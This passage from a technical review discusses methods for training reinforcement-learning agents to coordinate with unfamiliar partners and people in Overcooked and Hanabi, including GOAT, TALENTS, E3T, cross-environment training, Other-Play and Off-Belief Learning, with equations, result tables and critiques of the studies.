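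The kitchen's difficulty better explains that difference, though the evidence comes from only one new kitchen. With two ingredients there are more workable plans, so a population trained without human data is more likely to miss the ones people use. A recording of people contains some of those plans, however many others are possible. CoMeDi's failure to discover tomatoes is an extreme case. Strouse's group anticipated this problem, warning that a complex game might need an impractically large number of seeds.

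Part of the reversal may also come from a weak version of Fictitious Co-Play in Liang's study. Its population had eight seeds instead of 32, though a reduction of that size had made only a modest difference in Strouse's tests. Something else was probably wrong too, because Fictitious Co-Play scored about a third as much as the maximum-entropy agent in Liang's study, but only about 10% less than that agent in Yu's study with people in Counter Circuit.

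The maximum-entropy agent is therefore a fairer comparison. The clone-trained agent scored 23 points lower than it in Counter Circuit and 21 points higher in Multi-strategy Counter, so human recordings helped more where there were more ways to play. But a good score in the harder kitchen did not require them, since GAMMA reached 88.3 there with artificial agents alone.

### Searching for partners the agent handles badly

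GAMMA draws its partners without regard to what the agent has already learned, so late in training many games are with partners it can handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, add a second network, the adversary, which looks for partners that the agent still handles badly. They call the method Generative Online Adversarial Training (GOAT). Each round has four steps:

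1. The program draws a random $z$, and the adversary turns it into another style, $z'$.
2. The decoder plays in style $z'$, once with a copy of itself and once with the agent.
3. The program subtracts the second score from the first. This difference is the agent's regret.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary to choose styles with higher regret, and adjusts the agent to score higher with the partners it gets.

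If $\mu$ is the partner, the regret is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\mu)=S(\mu,\mu)-S(\pi,\mu)$$

A simpler adversary would look for the partner with the lowest score $S(\pi,\mu)$. This is a minimax search, because the agent maximizes the same score that the adversary minimizes. It works in competitive games, but in a cooperative game the easiest way to lower the score is to stop cooperating. Suppose the agent always uses the top pot:

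| Possible partner | Score with its copy | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the top pot | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Uses the bottom pot | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the top pot only after a secret signal | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A minimax adversary gains nothing by choosing the bottom-pot partner over the motionless one. Once the agent learns to follow its partner to the bottom pot, the pair scores 8, and the adversary has even more reason to choose the motionless partner, from which the agent learns nothing about coordination. An adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose the motionless partner, because that partner scores no better with a copy of itself than with the agent. This adversary chooses the bottom-pot partner until the agent learns to follow, and then chooses a different partner.

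However, regret doesn't exclude the partner with the secret signal, which has the highest regret in the table for the same reason that LIPO tends to produce saboteurs. GOAT relies on the decoder to keep such partners out. The decoder's weights are frozen, so the adversary can choose among the styles the decoder already generates but can't train it to generate saboteurs. The decoder learned those styles from maximum-entropy agents, which had no incentive to develop secret signals.

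An experiment by Chaudhary and colleagues suggests that they go too far in describing everything the decoder produces as valid cooperation. A minimax adversary using the same frozen decoder found a partner that stood in a corner and did nothing. This adversary mostly stayed in that region of $z$, while the regret-maximizing adversary moved between regions during training. The agent trained with regret also scored higher with a human proxy. Both safeguards therefore matter, because the frozen decoder makes deliberate sabotage unlikely and regret steers the search away from partners who are merely useless.

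Regret underestimates how much an agent could improve with clumsy or inconsistent partners, because it treats a partner's score with a copy of itself as the best score anyone could get with that partner. For example, two players who each pick the top pot at random 40% of the time average 4.48 together. An agent that always uses the top pot averages 4 with one of them, so the measured regret is only 0.48. An agent that watched its partner and followed would average 8.8, so the real shortfall is 4.8. GOAT may therefore neglect the kind of unskilled partner that helped Fictitious Co-Play so much.

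### GOAT with 40 people

Chaudhary's group tested GOAT with 40 people from Prolific in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. Each person played one game with each of six agents: GOAT, GAMMA trained on a maximum-entropy population, and agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi, maximum entropy and behavior cloning.

In Counter Circuit, GOAT did not differ significantly from GAMMA ($p=.35$) or the maximum-entropy agent ($p=1.0$). The researchers suggest that all three were close to the best possible score. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method. GOAT also beat the clone-trained agent in both kitchens, which weakens the case that hard kitchens need human data.

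The gain is impressively large, but the statistics are hard to trust. Forty people played six games each, for a total of 240, or about 20 per agent in each kitchen. The paper reports p-values as small as $10^{-180}$, which is implausible for so few games, and doesn't explain what counted as an observation. The study also left out GAMMA with human-adaptive sampling, which had the highest score in 2024. That agent's lead over ordinary GAMMA in Multi-strategy Counter was only 5%, so GOAT might well have beaten it there too. But nobody has compared a regret search with and without human games.

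### Recognizing the partner during play

With GAMMA and GOAT, the agent has to infer what kind of partner it has. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced TALENTS, which gives the agent an explicit guess about its partner's type. Much like GAMMA, TALENTS trains an autoencoder on the games of artificial agents, but it then sorts the playing styles into clusters. During training, the agent is given its partner's cluster, and each cluster makes some of the agent's actions more likely and others less likely.

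With a new partner, the program has to infer the cluster. At every timestep, the decoder predicts the partner's action in the style of each cluster $c$. The loss $\ell_c$ is small if that cluster gave a high probability to what the partner actually did. The program then updates a weight for each of the $K$ clusters:

$$w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\,e^{-\eta\ell_c}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta\ell_j}}+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

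The agent plays as if its partner belonged to the cluster with the largest weight. The fraction moves weight toward clusters that predict well, and $\eta$ sets the speed. The last term is the "fixed share" that every cluster receives regardless of how well it predicts. With four clusters and the researchers' setting of $\alpha=0.4$, no weight can fall below 0.1, so the agent can change its guess within a few timesteps. Without this share, a partner who had played one way for 1,200 timesteps might have to play another way for about as long before the guess changed. When the researchers swapped partners halfway through a game, a version without the share kept its old guess and earned less in the second half.

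*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer paper on the same method, compares TALENTS with GAMMA and with a plain best response to the original population. The kitchens have two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. The test partners were new artificial agents with biased rewards, and these are the scores when the training population also consisted of such agents:

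| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS also won the first three kitchens with Fictitious Co-Play and maximum-entropy populations. It lost Forced Coordination to the plain best response every time. In that kitchen, neither cook can finish an order alone, so games with incompetent partners bring almost no reward to learn from. The training made this worse by choosing difficult partners more often, which makes sense only if the agent can learn from them.

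The researchers then recruited 119 people, each of whom played a four-minute game with each of the three agents in one kitchen (Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination). TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents, and people found it more fluent and trustworthy than the plain best response. The degrees of freedom suggest only about 85 people remained in the analysis of scores after the researchers removed inactive participants. The published test combines the three kitchens, so it doesn't show whether TALENTS also lost in Forced Coordination when it played with people.

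None of the TALENTS agents was trained on human play, and the study included no agent trained with behavior-cloned partners. The researchers acknowledge that the agent can adapt only to people who play somewhat like the artificial agents in its training data. The autoencoder could learn from human recordings instead, and its clusters would then represent types of real players, but the researchers have not tested this.

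## Varying the situations rather than the partners

Carroll and colleagues left two conjectures open in 2019. The cloned human may have helped only because its erratic play took the agent into more states, and self-play might work with people if the agent trained in many kitchens instead of one. If either is right, an agent may be able to get its variety from the situations it practices in, without recordings of people or a carefully built population of partners. Five papers published since 2023 test versions of this idea in Overcooked, four of them with real people.

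### A partner that acts at random half the time

A cheap way to get an erratic partner without recordings is to take the agent's own copy and replace some of its actions with random ones. This is close to the comparison missing from the 2019 study. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, built their method, E3T, on such a partner:

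$$\pi_p=(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_e+\epsilon\,\pi_r$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the agent's current policy and $\pi_r$ picks each of the six actions with equal probability. The researchers set $\epsilon$ to 0.5 in four of the five standard kitchens, so half of the partner's actions were random. In Forced Coordination they set it to 0, because an agent paired with a very random partner earns too little reward there to learn from.

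Suppose the agent in the two-pot kitchen has settled on the top pot, where a pair earns 10, and its partner now picks a pot at random half the time. The partner therefore goes to the bottom pot, worth 8, in a quarter of the rounds. An agent that always uses the top pot earns 7.5 on average, while one that watches and follows earns $0.75\times10+0.25\times8=9.5$. Random noise is enough to make following the better strategy here, even though it contains no information about people.

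In a real kitchen, though, choosing a pot takes many actions, and the program randomizes each one separately. If the other pot is four steps away and the copy's policy never heads there, the probability that the partner takes those four steps in a row is $(1/12)^4$, about 1 in 21,000. Random actions produce a partner that hesitates and wanders, but rarely one that consistently follows a different plan.

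E3T also has a second network that predicts the partner's next action from the partner's last five states and actions. The agent receives this prediction as part of its input. In Coordination Ring, the network correctly predicted about 55% of a human proxy's actions after training with a partner that was half random, and about 40% after training with an exact copy of the agent.

Training one E3T agent took 1.9 hours, compared with 7.6 for Fictitious Co-Play and 17.9 for Maximum Entropy Population training. Paired with human proxies, E3T averaged 114 points over the five kitchens. The maximum-entropy agent averaged 90, Fictitious Co-Play 72 and self-play 66.

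Yan and colleagues then had 20 people play 30 one-minute games each, half with E3T and half with the maximum-entropy agent. E3T scored higher on average, and people rated it as more intelligent and more cooperative. The other agents' scores with people came from earlier studies, so only the comparison with the maximum-entropy agent is direct. The researchers also used scores with human proxies to choose which trained agents to use, so the selection relied on human data.

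### Starting games in states that strangers reach

Random actions change both the partner's behavior and the states the agent sees. Gessler and colleagues separated the two in their work on OvercookedV2.

They illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. This lights a numbered bulb, which Bob sees before guessing the animal. Whichever button Alice presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always guess correctly without a convention. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, the agents failed with partners from other pairs. Each Alice had a favorite button, so each Bob had learned only what its own Alice's bulbs meant. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

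To test whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, they trained ten agents by self-play and changed only where the training games started:

1. All ten agents play with one another, and the program saves every tenth state from these games.
2. Each agent goes back to training with its own copy, but every game starts from one of the saved states.
3. The program repeats both steps ten times in the course of training.

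Two different agents never learn together, so they have no opportunity to develop a shared convention. The total amount of training stays the same. These are the average scores with and without the saved states:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with own copy | Ordinary self-play, with another agent | Saved states, with own copy | Saved states, with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
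| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, separately trained agents already worked well together. In the other three, the saved states greatly raised the cross-play scores, and no pair failed completely any more. Gessler's group concludes that failures in Overcooked come largely from poor coverage of states, and that the game is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. If they are right, a method that does well in Overcooked may have solved only the problem of unfamiliar states.

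"Largely" is accurate for Forced Coordination, where almost the whole gap closed. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, agents still lost about a quarter of their score when they played with partners they hadn't trained with. Some of that loss may come from real conventions, such as which way to walk around the ring.

The agents were also unusually well prepared for the test, because the saved states came from games between the same ten agents that the researchers later paired. Each agent had practiced in the situations its test partners create, but a person would create different ones. The result is good evidence about why self-play agents fail with each other, but it doesn't show that the agents would cope with people.

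The researchers also played with the agents from the 2019 study, including the clone-trained one. When the researchers did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down. This informal check suggests that practice with a clone had also left large gaps in the agent's experience.

### Closing off parts of the game

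Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get partners to follow a different plan for a whole game by penalizing them for coming near certain states. The partner's reward is

$$\tilde R=R-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s\in\tilde{\mathcal S}}\frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal S}$ is a small set of blocked states, usually just one, and $\epsilon$ is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program draws the blocked states from earlier games. The kitchen itself doesn't change, but the partner plays as if part of it were closed.

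In the two-pot kitchen, a penalty of more than 2 for meeting at the top pot makes the bottom pot the better choice. A partner with this penalty goes to the bottom pot every time, a convention that self-play would have abandoned. Hidden-Utility Self-Play also changes the partner's reward, but it needs a designer to list the events that people might like or dislike, whereas here the program picks the states itself.

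Some states are essential, such as the one in which a cook picks up a plate, and a partner that avoids them is useless. The method therefore estimates how much return the pair loses when a state is blocked, and chooses state $\tilde s$ to block with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde s))$, where $\Delta V$ is the estimated loss. The weight $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the method can block any state early in training but later mostly avoids blocking essential ones.

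Two policies train at the same time. The partner policy learns to play with certain states blocked and receives as input which ones they are. The agent policy trains on the ordinary reward, playing half its games with a copy of itself and half with the partner policy. Kang's group also adopted E3T's random actions and its network for predicting the partner.

The benefit was clearest in a game where four agents have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Every method scored over 940 when its agents played with copies of themselves. In cross-play, where agents are paired with agents from other training runs, the state-blocking agent scored 957 and the next best, Fictitious Co-Play, scored 236. In Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout, state blocking scored 316 in cross-play and the closest competitor scored 175.

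In Counter Circuit, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time. The full agent scored 168 in cross-play. Without the blocked partners, which stuck to another route, it scored 38, the same as E3T in their comparison. These partners therefore made a large difference there, while random actions and predicting the partner's next move did very little. So which unfamiliar states the agent meets matters more than how many. A random action usually leads to a state only slightly off the normal path, and the partner then goes back to its usual plan.

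In the human study, Kang and colleagues had 40 people each play 35 one-minute games with seven kinds of agent across all five kitchens. The state-blocking agent scored highest in every kitchen ($p<.001$), had the fewest collisions per delivery, and received the highest ratings for smooth coordination. The researchers had tuned the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, which probably gave their agent some advantage. None of the other six agents had been trained with a behavior-cloned human model.

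### Self-play in billions of kitchens

The other conjecture from 2019 had to wait for faster simulators. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a single agent by self-play in a new kitchen every game. If $m$ is a kitchen drawn from the distribution $\mathcal M$, the agent maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal M}\big[S(\pi,\pi;m)\big]$$

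There is no population, and nothing rewards the agent for playing differently, so any benefit has to come from the kitchens.

Their generator starts with the walls of one of the five standard kitchens. It places the pots, onions, plates and serving areas at random where the cooks can reach them, sometimes adds extra ones, and rotates the result. This gives up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ kitchens. The simulator can run 10 million timesteps a minute on one graphics card, so the full 3 billion timesteps take about five hours. The researchers kept the five standard kitchens out of training and used them for tests.

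In cross-play on the standard kitchens, this agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play, E3T and ordinary self-play, even though only the other agents had trained there. In 100 further generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero because they had memorized sequences of moves for one room rather than learning how to make soup in any kitchen.

Jha and colleagues then tested the agents with 80 people, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agent scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play ($p<.001$), and also higher than self-play, but lower than E3T. A second version, which had another 100 million timesteps of self-play in the test kitchen, also scored lower than E3T, so unfamiliarity with the kitchen can't fully explain the difference.

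People nevertheless preferred the cross-environment agents. They rated the original version the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating, and they rated the version with extra practice significantly above E3T ($p<.01$). The original version also collided with people least often. The researchers think it had learned to keep out of its partner's way, which is useful in almost any kitchen, and that this sometimes lowered the score when the person was following a poor plan.

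These results support the second conjecture quite well. Self-play in a single kitchen prepared agents poorly for working with people, but varying the kitchens made it much better. The test kitchens were partly familiar to the agents, though, because the generator reuses their walls. An agent that later plays in Counter Circuit has already practiced in many kitchens with the same long counter in the middle and different places for the pots and onions.

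### Varied partners in varied kitchens

Varying the layout doesn't remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues tested the cross-environment agent in the game where two players have to meet at one of two goals. It handled new goal positions well with a familiar partner. Its score dropped with an unfamiliar partner, and when both the partner and the goal positions were new, it earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners. This makes sense because a rule such as "take the goal farther to the left" works wherever the goals are. Another training run can just as easily settle on the goal to the right, and training on varied positions doesn't push either agent to change its rule.

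Their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, adds partners in two stages. The researchers first train several agents separately by self-play in generated kitchens, using Jha's generator. They take six of these and keep an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play, which gives 18 partners. A new agent then trains with the frozen partners, also in generated kitchens:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal M,\;\mu\sim\mathcal P}\big[S(\pi,\mu;m)\big]$$

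where $\mathcal P$ is the set of partners.

According to Zhang's group, Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine varied partners with varied kitchens and had not got good results. The new method adds a second task for the agent's network, which is to predict the next state of the game. The network summarizes everything it has seen so far as a list of numbers, $z$. From $z$ and the agent's own action $a_t$, it predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$, and training penalizes it for a wrong prediction:

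$$L_{\text{pred}}=-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z,a_t)$$

The next state depends on the partner's actions as well as the rules of the kitchen. To predict that a pot will contain one more onion, the network has to predict that the partner will put one in. So $z$ comes to include information about the partner, even though the network receives no partner labels. E3T predicts the partner's action directly, whereas this network does so as part of predicting the next state.

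Cross-play scores fell clearly when the researchers removed the prediction task. A simple classifier could tell from $z$ whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The same classifier could not do this from the network of the plain cross-environment agent. Among human players, those classed as late checkpoints reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the classes matched reported experience only loosely.

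The agent also used this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while the upper pot has two onions and the closer, right-hand pot has one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the closer pot, since the partner will probably bring the next onion. With a beginner, it tends to fill the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

The researchers randomly assigned each of the study's 73 participants to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, where they played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents. Cross-Environment Co-Play significantly outscored the maximum-entropy agent, CoMeDi, Fictitious Co-Play, PACE and the plain cross-environment agent. Participants also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in their way. Like Jha's agent, it had never trained in the kitchens where it played with people.

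The comparison leaves out two important competitors, a clone-trained agent and E3T. E3T had outscored the plain cross-environment agent when playing with people. People also didn't play with a version that lacked the prediction task, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the partners and how much from prediction.

### The best agent did not have the most varied partners

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the partners in each population differed. They collected states from the agents' games and compared the agents' action probabilities in each one, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The number in parentheses is the divergence between the two most similar agents:

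| Partner population | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | All five kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 0.245 (0.089) | 0.334 (0.131) | 0.299 (0.089) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.384 (0.152) | 0.377 (0.137) | 0.309 (0.067) |
| Maximum entropy | 0.409 (0.124) | 0.366 (0.136) | 0.336 (0.005) |
| CoMeDi | 0.456 (0.169) | 0.493 (0.179) | 0.429 (0.079) |

CoMeDi, which trains its partners to be incompatible with one another, had by far the most varied population on average, at 0.429 compared with 0.299, but its final agent scored lower with people. The researchers point out that their own two most similar partners were farther apart than the most similar pair in any other population. This is true over all five kitchens, but in the two where people played, the winning agent's partners were the least varied by both measures.

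The measure counts differences in action that may not matter for coordination, a weakness that Sarkar and colleagues criticized. It also covers only the five standard kitchens, whereas the winning agent met its partners in a vast number of others. The same partner can lead the agent into very different situations when the pots and onions move. With these caveats, the table fits the view that in Overcooked the range of situations matters more than how much the partners differ in a given kitchen. Varied partners still have some use, since the plain cross-environment agent had none and did worse.

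### How far the rival explanation holds in Overcooked

There is good evidence for one part of the rival explanation, that an agent can learn to cook with strangers, including people, by practicing in enough different situations, without training on recordings of people. The clearest evidence comes from Gessler's experiment, which changed only the starting states and kept the partner the same. Jha's study shows that the benefit extends to human partners, at least in two kitchens.

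Nobody has directly tested the stronger claim that clones helped *only* by exposing the agent to more states. None of the four human studies included a clone-trained agent, so the comparison missing in 2019, between a clone and an equally erratic partner made without recordings, is still missing. Clones may still teach an agent something else useful, such as how long people tend to stand still.

The conjecture about many kitchens holds in a weaker form than Carroll's group had hoped. Varied kitchens greatly improved self-play, but agents trained with a randomized copy or with varied partners did even better.

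### When only one cook knows the recipe

In all of these kitchens, each cook sees every pot, every onion and the other cook, so an agent with enough experience can look at the room and do whatever is most useful. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to remove this advantage. Cooks see only the area near them. There are several recipes, and the current one is shown on a sign that is visible only from nearby, so often only one cook knows what to make.

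The researchers built three kinds of kitchen around this problem, each in a simpler and a harder version. In the first, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both players, but pressing it deducts points. The second has no button, and the pair learns whether the soup was right only after a delivery. The third has neither a button nor feedback, but the informed cook can demonstrate the recipe by putting an ingredient in the pot.

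They then repeated the experiment with saved starting states. A score below zero means that penalties outweighed the reward for correct soups:

| Kitchen | Saved states, with own copy | Saved states, with another agent | Ordinary self-play, with another agent | Fictitious Co-Play, with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button, simple | 156 | −17 | −55 | 46 |
| Button, ring | 165 | −16 | −12 | 6 |
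| Feedback, simple | 161 | −55 | −81 | 6 |
| Feedback, wide | 137 | −12 | −30 | 23 |
| Demonstration, simple | 170 | 112 | 36 | 1 |
| Demonstration, wide | 192 | 60 | 40 | 13 |

The remedy that had worked in the old kitchens mostly failed in these. Agents did well with copies of themselves but on average lost points with strangers in all four button and feedback kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play's scores were above zero everywhere but low, perhaps partly because the researchers used a small population.

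The agents had invented codes. For example, the informed cook would put a certain ingredient on the middle counter to tell its copy which soup to make, which avoided the penalty for pressing the button. When the partner was a stranger, the same signal led it to stop working or repeatedly deliver the wrong soup. More practice in unfamiliar states doesn't help here, because an onion on the counter looks the same whether it means onion soup, tomato soup or nothing.

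The exception in the table supports this explanation. Saved states raised the score from 36 to 112 in the simpler demonstration kitchen, where the informed cook can communicate by starting to cook. An onion in the pot is part of the soup, so a stranger can work out the recipe from it without knowing a code.

Agents could in principle agree on a code while they play, using the feedback from each delivery, but none of the methods that Gessler's group tested learned to do this well. Human recordings could help if people already tend to read a signal the same way, because the recordings will show how they read it. An agent that plays only with its own copies can't learn this, however many states it visits.

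## Hanabi: human conventions and hidden information

In OvercookedV2, agents that couldn't all see the recipe invented codes that unfamiliar partners misread. The card game Hanabi creates the same problem on almost every turn, and human players have their own conventions. Hanabi is therefore a better test than Overcooked of whether recordings of human play can teach an agent something that varied practice can't.

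### Cards that only the partner can see

Hanabi players work together to build five stacks of cards, one in each color, in order from 1 to 5. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5, which makes 50 cards. In the two-player game, each person holds five cards facing outward, so players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

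- Give a hint. The player names a color or a number and points out every card of that kind in the partner's hand. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card, which wins back a token.
- Play a card. If it comes next in its stack, the team scores a point. If it doesn't, the team loses one of its three lives.

The highest possible score is 25, and a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

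A Hanabi player has to choose among cards that only the partner can see, whereas a cook in the standard Overcooked kitchens can see everything. It usually takes two hints to identify a card completely, one for its color and one for its number, and the team doesn't have enough hints to do that for every card.

People therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives the example of a player who learns that their leftmost card is a 2 when some of the 1s are already on the table. Most players would assume that they can play it, although the hint doesn't reveal its color. Discards can also carry meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) lists the conventions of FireFlower, a hand-written Hanabi program. In one of them, a player deliberately discards a card that they know is playable to signal that their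 partner holds another copy.

### When "red" means "play your newest card"

Agents trained by self-play also develop conventions, but not ones that people would guess. The agents in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) averaged 24.2 points when playing with copies of themselves, under a rule that let teams keep their points after losing their last life. When one of them hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next in over 80% of cases. This convention is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card, and a single hint gets it played. The researchers estimated that the agents got about 40% of their information from conventions and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

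A self-play agent may use a hint of red or yellow to mean "play your newest card". A person who hears "red" would think about the red cards. Another self-play agent may not understand the code either, because the rules treat all colors alike and any of the ten possible pairs of colors could have that meaning. When Hu and colleagues tested self-play agents in 2020, the agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one pairing, an agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

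### Other-Play: training with shuffled colors

Hu's group proposed Other-Play to prevent such codes from forming. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabeling the game that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 possible rearrangements of the five colors, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi)$ is policy $\pi$ with its labels rearranged, the agent maximizes

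$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[S(\pi,\phi(\pi))\big]$$

The program shuffles the colors separately for each player before every training game. When one agent hints "red", its copy may receive "blue". The copy would receive one of the two code colors only 40% of the time, so the code is no longer worth using. The hint still points out the same cards, and the numbers don't change, so the agents can communicate through those.

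In the game with ten levers, Other-Play chooses the lever with a reward of 0.9, as two sensible strangers would. But it can help only with interchangeable choices. In the two-pot kitchen, one pot is worth 10 and the other 8, so they aren't interchangeable, and Other-Play becomes ordinary self-play. The agent then always goes to the top pot.

The researchers trained 12 Hanabi agents by each of four methods. Two of the methods included an additional task, in which the agent had to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or neither. These are the average scores:

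| Training | With own copy | With another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, although it has nothing to do with symmetries. Hu's group thinks the task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards.

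Twenty people from a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three ($p=.004$).

These averages include the points that teams earned before losing their last life. Teams lost their last life in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Under the usual rule those games score zero, so the self-play agent could not have averaged more than 3.75. This agent had scored 20.99 with self-play agents that differed from it only in random seed, so its cross-play score was a very poor guide to how it would do with people.

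Other-Play doesn't prevent every private code. One agent trained with it used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are relabeled. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding these symmetries is computationally hard in general. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the approach to learned symmetries that go beyond relabeling.

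### Off-Belief Learning: reading hints literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, try to remove private codes without using symmetries. They distinguish a hint's grounded meaning, which follows from the rules, from its conventional meaning, which depends on the partner's habits. For example, a green hint tells a player by rule that the card is green, but inferring that the card is also playable is correct only if the partner hints playable cards.

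Suppose a green card has a 30% chance of being playable, given everything else its owner can see. If the partner gives green hints only when the card is playable, the hint raises this to 100%. If the partner chooses moves at random, the hint is equally likely in both cases, and the probability stays at

$$\frac{0.3p}{0.3p+0.7p}=0.3$$

where $p$ is the chance of a green hint. An agent that interprets every past move as random therefore learns only what the rules guarantee.

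However, an agent that also expected random moves in the future would have no reason to give hints. Off-Belief Learning separates the two assumptions. Let $\tau$ be what the player has seen, $h$ the player's hidden hand, $\pi_0$ a random policy and $\pi_1$ the policy being trained. The value of action $a$ is

$$Q(a\mid\tau)=\sum_h B_{\pi_0}(h\mid\tau)\,Q^{\pi_1}(a\mid h,\tau)$$

The belief $B_{\pi_0}$ gives the probability of each hand, assuming everyone has played randomly so far. $Q^{\pi_1}$ is the player's expected return from action $a$ if everyone follows $\pi_1$ afterwards. During training, a second network draws possible hands from $B_{\pi_0}$, and the program simulates the next moves as if the player held those cards.

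Another guessing game illustrates this. Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob doesn't. She can switch on a light with no penalty, let Bob see the animal for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can guess, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stop for a reward of 0.5.

Self-play agents use the light as a code. When the researchers paired Alices and Bobs from separate runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10. An agent trained to play with a random Bob ends the game at once, because paying to show him the animal would be a waste. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob ignores the light but can use what he sees, so Alice paid to show him the animal in every pair, and they earned $10-5=5$.

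The method can then be repeated with the finished policy in place of the random one. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner's past moves came from a level-1 agent. Because level-1 agents give useful hints, the level-2 agent can infer that a hinted card is probably playable, much as people do. Hu's group proves that each level has only one solution for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, so separate training runs should arrive at the same conventions.

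They tested the agents with one another and with a clone made from games on the website Board Game Arena:

| Agent | With own copy | With another agent | With the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A pair of level-1 agents scored almost 21 points without conventions. They knew both the color and number of over 60% of the cards they played. Most of the improvement with the clone came at level 2, from assuming that partners give helpful hints. In three-player games, the best Off-Belief agent scored 14.09 with the clone, compared with 12.18 for Other-Play.

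This kind of reasoning can explain why people hint playable cards, but it probably can't recover a rule that a community simply agreed on, such as which card a hint refers to when three cards match it.

### Building human proxies for Hanabi

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides a standard test of how well agents cope with such rules. Its human proxies learned from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. The players all used the H-Group conventions, a large written collection of rules and techniques. Under these conventions, a hint that points out several cards concerns only one of them, and the rules specify which. In a three-player game, when one player gives a hint about a card that isn't playable yet, the player in between can infer that their own leftmost unhinted card is the one that must be played first, and play it without knowing what it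 is.

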